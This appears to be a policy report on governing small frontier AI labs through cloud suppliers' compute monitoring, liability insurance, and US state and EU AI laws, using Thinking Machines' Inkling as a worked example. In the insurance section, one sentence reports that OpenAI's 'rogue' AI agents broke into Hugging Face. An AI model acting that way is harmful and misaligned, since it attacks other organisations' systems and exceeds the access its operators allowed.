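Training an AI model leaves a recognisable pattern in power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested this software against customers trying to hide what they are doing. Power use alone is a poor guide because a climate simulation can produce much the same pattern.

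Cloud suppliers may find reinforcement learning harder to spot than pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing answers for the lab to grade, which looks a lot like serving users. This is a growing weakness in supplier oversight, since labs now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning.

Even with perfect detection, a supplier would learn only that a lab was training a large model. If two labs trained models of the same size on the same number of chips, but only one removed the dangerous biology papers from its data, they would use the same amount of electricity. A supplier can stop a lab and keep records for a later investigation, but it can't review the safety evidence.

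Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually change this. Special hardware would let a lab prove certain facts about a computing job, such as that it ran a particular test, without showing anyone the model. An investor could then check that the lab had tested the version it was about to publish. The method needs more research before anyone could rely on it for this.

A supplier's ordinary business records can still be useful once somebody knows what to look for. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had confirmed parts of the report from its own business records, without reading the customer's files. But it began its review only after the report appeared, and an employee's warning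 about a small lab could prompt a similar review.

### The size of a run like Inkling's

Inkling's pretraining took about 1.107 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the lab used chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips often sit idle waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed.

- Useful speed of one chip: 40% × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second
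- Chip-hours needed: 1.107 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7.7 million
- Time on 4,000 chips: 7.7 million ÷ 4,000 ≈ 1,920 hours, or 80 days
- Cost at $2 per chip-hour: about $15 million

Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent. Nvidia's B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to a price index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the B300 does about 2.25 times as much arithmetic per hour as the chip in this example, the run would take 3.4 million chip-hours and cost about $25 million. Neither total includes experiments, failed runs or reinforcement learning.

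A customer like this would stand out at a small cloud company, where it would be one of the biggest accounts. At Amazon, whose cloud business took in about $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $15 million is about a twentieth of 1% of one quarter's sales. But nobody can simply order 4,000 linked chips for 80 days online with a card. A salesperson negotiates the contract, and engineers set aside part of a data centre.

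The cluster's power use is also hard to miss. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would use about 134,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 a day, according to Ansari.

So a cloud company would certainly notice the customer, but it might not know whether to worry, because a company designing drugs or generating video might place the same order.

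If a lab had a gigawatt of computing capacity, its individual training runs would be much harder to notice. In principle, 400,000 of the chips in this example could repeat Inkling's pretraining in about 19 hours. A supplier watching for an unusually large job would see only a normal day's usage, so it would have to ask what the lab was training.

### The proposal to make suppliers check

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to do for AI roughly what banks do against money laundering. Their proposal would work like this:

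1. The provider makes a know-your-customer check on anyone who wants a very large amount of computing power. This means finding out who the customer is and what the service is for.
2. It keeps records of how many chips the customer uses and for how long.
3. It compares those records with what the customer has declared. If a lab says it is training several small models, for example, one long job running across every chip would suggest otherwise.
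4. It reports very large runs, or suspicious differences, to the government. The law could also forbid it to start a run until the lab proves that it has notified the government.
5. It slows, limits or suspends the service if the customer breaks the rules.

The last step is technically easy, because cloud companies already close accounts for nonpayment, but it is crude. A provider usually can't tell which of a lab's jobs involve a dangerous model without looking inside them, so it might have to cut off the whole lab, including the products the lab's customers depend on.

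President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started to put part of this into practice. Cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The order also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The 4,000 chips in the Inkling example could do 4 × 10¹⁸, a twenty-fifth of that threshold.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for identifying foreign customers in January 2024 but hadn't finalized them when President Trump took office a year later and revoked the order. In April 2026, Ansari judged that billing records were ready to use for oversight and that customer checks needed some engineering work but no new research. Yet the United States, the European Union and Britain still relied on developers' own figures for training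 compute, with no independent way to check them.

The idea survived mainly in export controls. A January 2026 rule lets the US government consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case if the seller meets strict conditions. These include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The House of Representatives also voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict renting chips remotely, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports.

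### What the clouds' own terms require

Heim and colleagues point out that cloud companies could put safety conditions in their terms of service and enforce them on their own, without waiting for a law.

When customers rent chips to train their own models, Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't appear to require them to test the models for dangerous capabilities or have a safety framework. The three companies' standard public terms forbid crimes, attacks on other computers and various kinds of harmful content. Their additional AI policies mostly cover the ready-made AI services they sell. A large lab's private contract might require more, but there is no public sign that one does.

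Suppliers' existing terms can still be powerful. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler little more than a day's notice before taking it offline, saying that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was down for about a month. A month's interruption to a training run would be very expensive for a lab, so a founder might take even a modest safety condition seriously.

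A cloud company could ask customers with large clusters for the 30 days' notice and test report described in the sample term for investors. As with investors, the first company to ask might lose business to its competitors.

### The remote-access rule

Since November 19, 2026, US law has put conditions on some access to computing power. For years before then, US export controls restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not renting them to Chinese companies in other countries. The government concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

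Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts selling that much computing power to such companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres that were already supplying these companies have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips.

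The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the chip in the Inkling example:

- One chip: 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units
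- Chips allowed below the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

The 4,000-chip cluster would be more than five times the limit. With 750 chips, Inkling's pretraining would take about 14 months. The rule is therefore roughly strict enough to catch a lab trying to repeat Inkling quickly, while letting much smaller customers through.

The rule is meant to protect national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop foreign companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. The dangers it lists include better weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which overlap with the dangers of a careless release, but the rule applies regardless of what a lab tests. A Chinese lab needs a licensed supplier even if its biology tests are excellent. American labs such as Thinking Machines, SSI and Reflection can rent as much computing power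 as they can afford, whether or not they run such tests.

But the rule shows that a government can make suppliers identify a customer, measure how much computing it gets and refuse to serve it. Basing that refusal on safety tests instead of the location of the customer's headquarters would be a big political change but a fairly small technical one.

### What happened to Moonshot

Moonshot had been short of chips for months, so it is a good test of how much a supplier's refusal hurts. In July, it paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 when demand exceeded its computing power, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). That month it also faced allegations that it had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop the model (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). In early November, when renting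 chips abroad was still legal, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

The new rule had an effect within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-November hourly price of a B300, a Blackwell chip, $150 million would buy about 21 million chip-hours, enough for six pretraining runs of Inkling's size.

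According to The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more. This forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot may have an interest in exaggerating the damage or playing it down. Still, a delay of six months or more would be much longer than any that an independent director or investor has obtained from a small frontier lab.

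The same report gives some reason to doubt that refusing chips can stop a determined lab. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is behind schedule on a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule may delay it further. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of that size. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. The larger model is also late partly because American labs have become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers, which is unrelated to chips.

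### Suppliers with other interests

AI suppliers often own part of a customer, compete with it, or both, while a bank that reports a suspicious customer usually does neither.

| Supplier | Lab | Other ties | Likely temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Thinking Machines | Shareholder; may provide half of the next funding round | Keep delivering |
| Google | SSI | Develops Gemini; its parent company, Alphabet, reportedly owns shares in SSI | Could go either way |
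| SpaceX | Reflection | Develops the Grok models | Delay a rival |

If Nvidia provides half of a $5 billion round, Thinking Machines will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia chips. If Nvidia refused to deliver them, it would lose a sale and damage its investment.

A supplier has even more reason to keep serving a lab that owes it money. Suppose a supplier gives a lab $500 million of computing power on credit, and the lab plans to repay it with revenue from its next model. If the supplier learns of a safety problem three weeks before the launch, it could lose the $500 million by suspending service.

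A supplier that competes with the lab has an incentive to cut it off. SpaceX will be able to end Reflection's access with 90 days' notice and doesn't need a safety reason. If it did give one, few people would believe it, because Reflection could say, perhaps correctly, that SpaceX wanted more time for its own model, Grok.

The risk that a supplier will favour a lab is a good reason not to leave safety decisions to suppliers, but it matters less for record-keeping. A supplier has little room to favour a lab if the law specifies which chip-hours it must report, and a government can compare the supplier's records with the lab's.

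### Ways around a supplier

A lab that wanted to avoid attention could **split its work** among several suppliers. If the Inkling run used 1,000 chips at each of four cloud companies, each company would see a job a quarter of the size. Pretraining across distant sites is slower because the chips must constantly exchange updates. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, since one site can generate answers and send only the finished text to another. Heim and colleagues propose that all providers report in the same format so a regulator can add up the pieces. The November rule counts linked data centres together, but a customer using several unconnected ones might still stay below the limit at each.

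A lab that is refused service could also switch suppliers. The Guardian reported that the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon. Thousands of linked chips are harder to replace at short notice than storage, so a refusal would probably delay a lab even if another supplier was willing. But the rule may have made it easier for American labs to find willing suppliers. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

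A lab can also own its chips. The chip maker then knows what it sold and where it delivered the chips, but sees no usage records. Heim and colleagues would require companies that own large clusters to follow the same rules as cloud customers, which would mean trusting a lab to report on itself.

Chips that measured their own use could solve this. An H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to help find faults, and the owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to matter. Most of the labs in question plan to release their next models well before then.

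Better methods will also make the runs smaller. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching Inkling a year later would take about 1.3 million chip-hours. A lab could do that in about ten weeks on 750 chips, without crossing the November threshold. Any limit has to fall over time to keep covering runs that reach the same capability, and it will then also cover many more harmless customers.

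Finally, a supplier has **no control over published weights**. Running or fine-tuning a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training it did, so a criminal could do either while staying far below any limit meant for frontier labs.

### Privacy and power over rivals

A lab has good reason to keep its computing records private. Anyone who knows how many chips it used, and for how long, can estimate its training compute, and a sudden increase in chip use may be a sign that a new model is coming. Before Anthropic's December disclosure, the cloud companies that hosted its training could probably have estimated that figure better than other outsiders did. Two of them, Amazon and Google, also develop their own models.

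Heim and colleagues answer that the checks would cover only a few large companies, whose business records raise fewer privacy concerns than personal data. Providers would keep the detailed records and hand them over only when the law required it. This answer works better for individuals than for small labs, which could lose a lot if a supplier's sales staff shared those records with the team building a competing model. A rule could forbid such sharing and require the supplier to keep the records with a separate compliance team, but a lab would struggle to prove a leak.

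A more serious worry is that three or four private cloud companies could end up deciding who may train a frontier model. Parler's month offline shows how little a customer can do about a sudden refusal. Small labs are among the few potential competitors to the companies that own the clouds. Slow or expensive customer checks may also push labs towards the biggest suppliers, which can most easily afford compliance staff. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because so few customers would qualify, but those few include most of the firms that might challenge the leaders.

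A narrower power would reduce the danger. A government office, rather than the supplier, could decide whether a lab had met a published condition, such as giving notice of a large training run or completing an agreed set of tests. If the lab had not, the supplier would suspend only new training capacity, for a fixed period, while the lab appealed. People already using the lab's models would keep their service, and a rival that owned the data centre would have no say in how long the suspension lasted.

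## What insurers can require

An insurer can ask for every test result before it agrees to cover a lab, whereas a cloud company can cut off the lab's access to chips but usually can't see its safety evidence. The insurer's influence depends on how badly the lab needs the policy, and a founder who is willing to go without insurance can refuse its requests.

### How underwriting works as oversight

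Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a customer and on what terms. It starts with an application form. For a lab that publishes open weights, the form could ask which dangerous-capability tests the lab ran, which version of the model it tested, and whether anyone besides the founder can delay a release. If the insurer discovers an important false answer, it can often cancel the policy and refuse to pay.

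The insurer sets the premium, the limit (the most it will pay) and the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays first). It can exclude some kinds of harm, require an audit, inspect the lab during the year and investigate after an incident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that insurers sometimes pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

Refusing to renew a policy can be a serious threat. Many liability policies are "claims-made", meaning they pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If a lab publishes a dangerous model and its insurer then refuses to renew, the lab may have no cover for later claims, even though people can still use the weights. But the insurer also avoids those later claims. If the risk from a published model is spread evenly over five years, an insurer that leaves after one year bears only a fifth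 of it.

Yearly renewal is also too infrequent for a lab like Thinking Machines that launches several models a year. The policy would have to require the lab to give the insurer notice and test results before each release, much like the sample term for investors.

The best reason to involve insurers is that they gain nothing from an early launch. A venture fund might make fifty times its money if the lab succeeds, while the insurer can at most keep the premium.

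### Which policy would pay

A lab might buy four ordinary kinds of business insurance. The details vary from one contract to another, but the usual pattern is this:

| Policy | What it normally pays for | If the lab's model seriously harmed strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' and officers' liability (D&O) | Claims that directors or executives ran the company badly | Might pay if shareholders sued afterwards; usually excludes claims for injuries |
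| Professional liability (for software firms, "tech E&O") | Customers' financial losses from a faulty product or service | Might pay a business customer; usually excludes injuries |
| Cyber | Break-ins and data leaks at the lab itself | Probably nothing if criminals used the model to attack somebody else |
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their property | The best fit, unless it has an AI exclusion |

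Even general liability insurance has large gaps. If criminals used a lab's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the policy might cover injuries to patients, but standard policies don't treat lost data as property damage. If a terrorist used the model to make a pathogen, the claims would be for injuries, but many policies exclude communicable diseases. The limits are also low, often $1 million per incident for a small company, though a lab can buy more.

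The hospital's own cyber policy might pay for the shutdown, and its insurer could then sue the lab to recover the money. The policy is less certain to pay if an AI agent attacks without a human directing it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* pointed out that most cyber policies require an unauthorised human actor or malicious code from such a person.

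Directors and officers (D&O) insurance does little for people outside the company, but it may give an insurer more influence over a founder than any other coverage. Venture investors commonly require it, it protects the founder's own money, and a sensible independent director won't join a board without it. A D&O insurer could reasonably ask whether the board sees safety results, because shareholders might later sue the directors for ignoring those results.

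### Insurers are excluding AI

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

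Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a learning system trained on data that can create content or responses (Big “I”, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). That describes everything a frontier lab sells. A lab with this exclusion would still be covered if a visitor slipped in its lobby, but not if its model helped someone carry out a mass poisoning.

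More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage, and regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions they request, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

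Insurers find AI hard to price partly because its losses vary widely. In Allen's examples of false or harmful AI output and related disputes, losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's invented refund policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Thousands of businesses may also rely on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that this concentration of risk was the clearest new problem for insurers. The paper relied on insurers' public statements, not their contracts.

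A small lab that serves its model through an API can at least tell an insurer how many businesses use the model, but nobody can count the businesses running downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Policies that come with tests

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI, and some of them test the customer's system first.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, offers up to $50 million of cover. Customers must first meet its safety standard, AIUC-1, which includes quarterly tests by outsiders. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI companies were already walking back their voluntary commitments and that government rules were hard to get right, so insurance offered a third way to align incentives.

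AIUC-1 suits a business deploying an AI agent better than a lab deciding whether to publish weights. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the security, safety and reliability of these agents, with no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Three of the co-authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. Zeltser points out that AIUC also accredits its own auditors, while the better-established ISO 42001 standard relies on accredited certification bodies.

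Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. The customer and the insurer agree on a target for a system's accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the system misses it. This gives Munich Re a strong reason to examine the system carefully. But a model could meet its accuracy target and still give users correct instructions for making a pathogen.

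Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses from inaccurate answers, poor performance and the actions of AI agents. Reinsurance News reports that Armilla's arrangement with the insurer Chaucer offers at least $25 million of AI cover per organisation, separate from $10 million for cyber incidents.

No small frontier lab seems to have announced a policy like these. ElevenLabs, a well-funded AI voice company, became a named AIUC customer in February 2026, but it isn't building general-purpose frontier models. Companies rarely publicise their insurance, so Thinking Machines, SSI or Reflection may have cover that nobody has reported.

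### Even the largest labs can't buy enough

OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, although one source said the figure was much lower. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the sources all agreed the cover fell far short of the possible claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the cover, said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that provide AI models.

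Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its copyright settlement. Before its public offering, the company also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but it adds no outside scrutiny unless another insurer takes on part of the risk. At a founder-controlled lab, the founder could control both the application for coverage and its approval.

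### The judgment-proof problem

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof, so the threat of being sued doesn't fully deter it. Suppose a lab worth $12 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and could remove that risk with a precaution that costs $200 million a year. For simplicity, assume the victims would always win in court.

- Expected harm: 1% × $50 billion = $500 million a year
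- Owners' expected loss, capped by limited liability: 1% × $12 billion = $120 million a year

The precaution costs $200 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But the owners would reject it, because it would save them only $120 million.

A $1 billion policy hardly changes this. The insurer's expected loss is 1% × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. Even if it cut the premium by that whole amount in return for the precaution, the owners would save only $130 million. With a policy limit of L, they would accept the precaution only if

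1% × ($12 billion + L) ≥ $200 million, which means L ≥ $8 billion.

That is 160 times AIUC's $50 million limit. With a $50 million policy, the insurer's expected loss would be only $500,000 a year, about the price of one basic outside audit. The insurer would have little reason to pay for an audit every year, even if the audit eliminated the risk.

Insurance could help more if the founder is too optimistic. A founder who thinks the yearly risk is 0.01% would put the owners' expected loss at only $1.2 million and might skip even a cheap precaution. An insurer that put the risk at 1% would charge at least $10 million for a $1 billion policy, and would offer a discount for safety work that reduced the risk. Trout counts founders' overconfidence as one of the main problems insurers could correct. But a founder who thinks the premium is far too high can decline the policy.

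Insurance can also make a lab less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose an accident would cause only $1 billion of harm. Without insurance, a 1% annual risk of that accident costs the owners an expected $10 million a year. With a $1 billion policy, the insurer bears that loss, and the owners no longer gain from reducing the risk unless the insurer notices and lowers the premium. So a policy without inspections could be worse for safety than no policy.

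### Whether insurers have made other fields safer

Insurers have had some success in improving safety. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was starting fires. Shops and insurers came to expect the lab's safety mark. Insurers also paid for the crash-test ratings that influenced car design. Workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and Trout and colleagues partly credit insurers' inspectors and safety engineers.

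These examples can't show how much of the improvement came from insurance. Cars also became safer because of better roads, seat-belt laws and emergency medicine, and workplace injuries fell after laws clarified employers' liability and made insurance compulsory. Insurers in these fields could also learn from thousands of similar accidents, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

The best-known sceptics are the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) collects cases in which insurers failed to reduce risk. In Trout's summary of the sceptics' examples, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate and, in some cases, encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. If an insurer pays for a new safety test, its rivals may use the results for free.

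Cyber insurance is probably the closest comparison, because the technology changes quickly and criminals cause many of the losses. Cyber insurers send long questionnaires about security and give discounts when it is good. Supporters cite both practices, as *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* does, but a questionnaire doesn't show that there are fewer successful attacks.

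A 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as described by Allen, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped fund more attacks. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that most damage from malicious hackers is uninsured.

Allen thinks AI insurance could avoid these failures with shared data on incidents and licensed outside verifiers. That seems plausible, though the nonprofit Fathom, which designed the verifier scheme he recommends, paid for his research. Abraham and another scholar, Catherine Sharkey, are less worried about the supply of cover, and argued in May 2026 that a market for AI insurance would develop as the cyber market did. If they are right, labs will be able to buy policies, but the record of cyber insurance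 gives little reason to expect that the policies will make the labs safer.

Trout's explanation of when insurance works gives some hope for catastrophic risks. Customers can stop buying a product that harms them, but strangers harmed by a lab have no such influence, so insurers have more to correct. Misuse is a harder problem, and Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse of AI.

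### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

A government could make insurance compulsory so that founders can't decline it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed requiring frontier developers to insure against events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. The developer would be liable up to a fixed limit even if it had been careful (strict liability), and victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers.

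Trout's later paper recommends a narrow requirement with high limits, because a broad one with low limits would mostly pay for routine accidents. It also recommends barring labs from meeting the requirement solely through captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Ideally, a few major developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would have good reason to inspect the others, since it would have to help pay for their accidents.

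The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear power. If a reactor has an accident today, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million. Nuclear operators then jointly pay up to about $13 billion more. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

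Such a scheme would not suit small labs well. If ten labs shared a $13 billion layer equally, each could owe $1.3 billion, or 65% of what Thinking Machines raised in 2025. Fees based on revenue would be more affordable, but a lab with no product, like SSI, would pay almost nothing however dangerous its research was. Larger members could also use the mutual's safety rules to keep out a rival. A law that covered only a few major developers might miss the labs least able to pay for a disaster.

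Allen also notes that it is easy to tell when an American commercial reactor has had an accident, because there are roughly a hundred of them, all in known places and under one federal regulator. A faulty AI model, by contrast, could cause losses at thousands of businesses around the world. With open weights, it may not be clear whose model an attacker used.

A state backstop can encourage carelessness if developers expect the government to pay. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence that America's terrorism insurance programme has done this. They prefer Price-Anderson because the industry has to pay first. In return for a backstop, a government could demand better security, more disclosure or a contribution to the cost. For a small lab, the most useful condition might be proof that an outsider tested the exact version it plans to release.

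### When a small lab would need cover

A lab has little reason to insure against lawsuits that victims probably can't win. Suppose the victims in the earlier example had only a 25% chance of winning. Even if the lab had enough insurance to pay for all the harm, its expected liability would be 25% × $500 million, or $125 million a year. The $200 million precaution still wouldn't be worth it to the owners and insurers together, whatever the size of the policy. The victims would need at least a 40% chance of winning ($200 million ÷ $500 million) for the precaution to be worth its cost.

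Today a hospital suing for negligence would have to show that the lab was careless, which is difficult when there is no agreed standard for testing open models. The lab could argue that a criminal's deliberate act was the real cause. It could also use the marginal-risk standard as a defence, claiming that the attacker would otherwise have used another model that was just as good.

A law on catastrophic harm could address these obstacles by making the developer strictly liable for certain kinds of harm and stating that neither a criminal's involvement nor the existence of similar models is a complete defence. It would still have to specify who pays when nobody can identify the model that caused the harm. Trout and colleagues discuss one proposal to make the rest of the industry cover what the responsible company can't pay, which might be extended to these cases.

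Strict liability would be hard on a lab whose model added almost nothing to what people could already download. A legislature could limit it to models above a fixed level of dangerous capability, but someone would then have to measure each model's capability before release.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, would instead let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a lab risked a catastrophe. The lab would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

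Stricter liability would give a well-funded lab more reason to buy insurance, but a lab without the assets to pay damages could still go uninsured and risk an accident. The law would therefore have to require proof of cover before a lab published a model or, for a lab like SSI, before its staff started using a much stronger one. The requirement could start only once insurers or a mutual offered large enough policies, because otherwise it would amount to a ban on frontier models from small labs.

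## Which laws reach a small lab

A law that made labs buy insurance would first have to define which labs it covers. Existing AI safety laws in three American states and the European Union define their coverage very differently. Small frontier labs mostly fall below the American thresholds, but some appear to be above the European one.

### Two tiers in three states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

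New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests and copy much of California's wording.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Extra duties of a large one |
|---|---|---|
| What to publish with a new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' part in them |
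| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | The same |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
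| Outside audit | None | Every year in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Fines under these laws | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

The duties on the left are very light. A small lab could meet the first one with a web page that never mentions safety. Thinking Machines Lab's card for Inkling goes well beyond that duty, describing tests for flattery and emotional dependence as well as for weapons. Every frontier developer must also follow the whistleblower rules. None of the three laws sets a fine for a small developer that fails to report an incident, though California's attorney general might be able to act under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

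Affiliates matter more than usual at a founder-controlled lab, because the laws count the revenue of any company under common control. If the founder of a 100-person lab also controlled a business with $600 million in revenue, the lab would be a large frontier developer as soon as it trained a big enough model. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the lab, so a minority stake held by Nvidia does not add Nvidia's revenue to the lab's.

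Some of the duties on large developers would be more useful at small ones. New York will require large private developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. Google's ownership is well known, but outsiders know very little about who controls SSI. Illinois will bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and ban audit fees that depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

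None of the three laws lets an official stop a release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban.

The laws' definitions exclude risk from information that people can already get in similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. A lab can therefore cite a textbook to show that the information is already available, but it can't cite a rival's open-weight model, which is the comparison the marginal-risk standard relies on.

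A well-funded small lab could soon enter the first tier. At the chip speeds and prices used earlier for Inkling's pretraining, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million to $220 million. That is less than 5% of the $5 billion or more that Thinking Machines has been trying to raise. The second tier is much further away because it depends on revenue, which doesn't include money from investors.

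### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Unless it successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

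Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each model.

Inkling appears to cross the EU threshold. Its pretraining took an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is only about 11% above the threshold, a small margin given that the estimate comes from a rough formula. But the EU also counts later training, and the Commission's guidelines include computing used to make synthetic training data, so the true total is probably higher.

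Thinking Machines evidently accepts that the AI Act applies to it. On the day it released Inkling, it published its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which the act requires. The summary gives July 15, 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market and names a European representative. There is no public sign that the lab has notified the Commission about systemic risk, though it could have done so privately. It also does not seem to have published the kind of safety framework the code calls for.

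In the same document, the lab answered "No" when asked whether it had signed the code. That question concerns the code's copyright commitments, and a company can sign the safety chapter alone, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2025. The lab may therefore still have made safety commitments.

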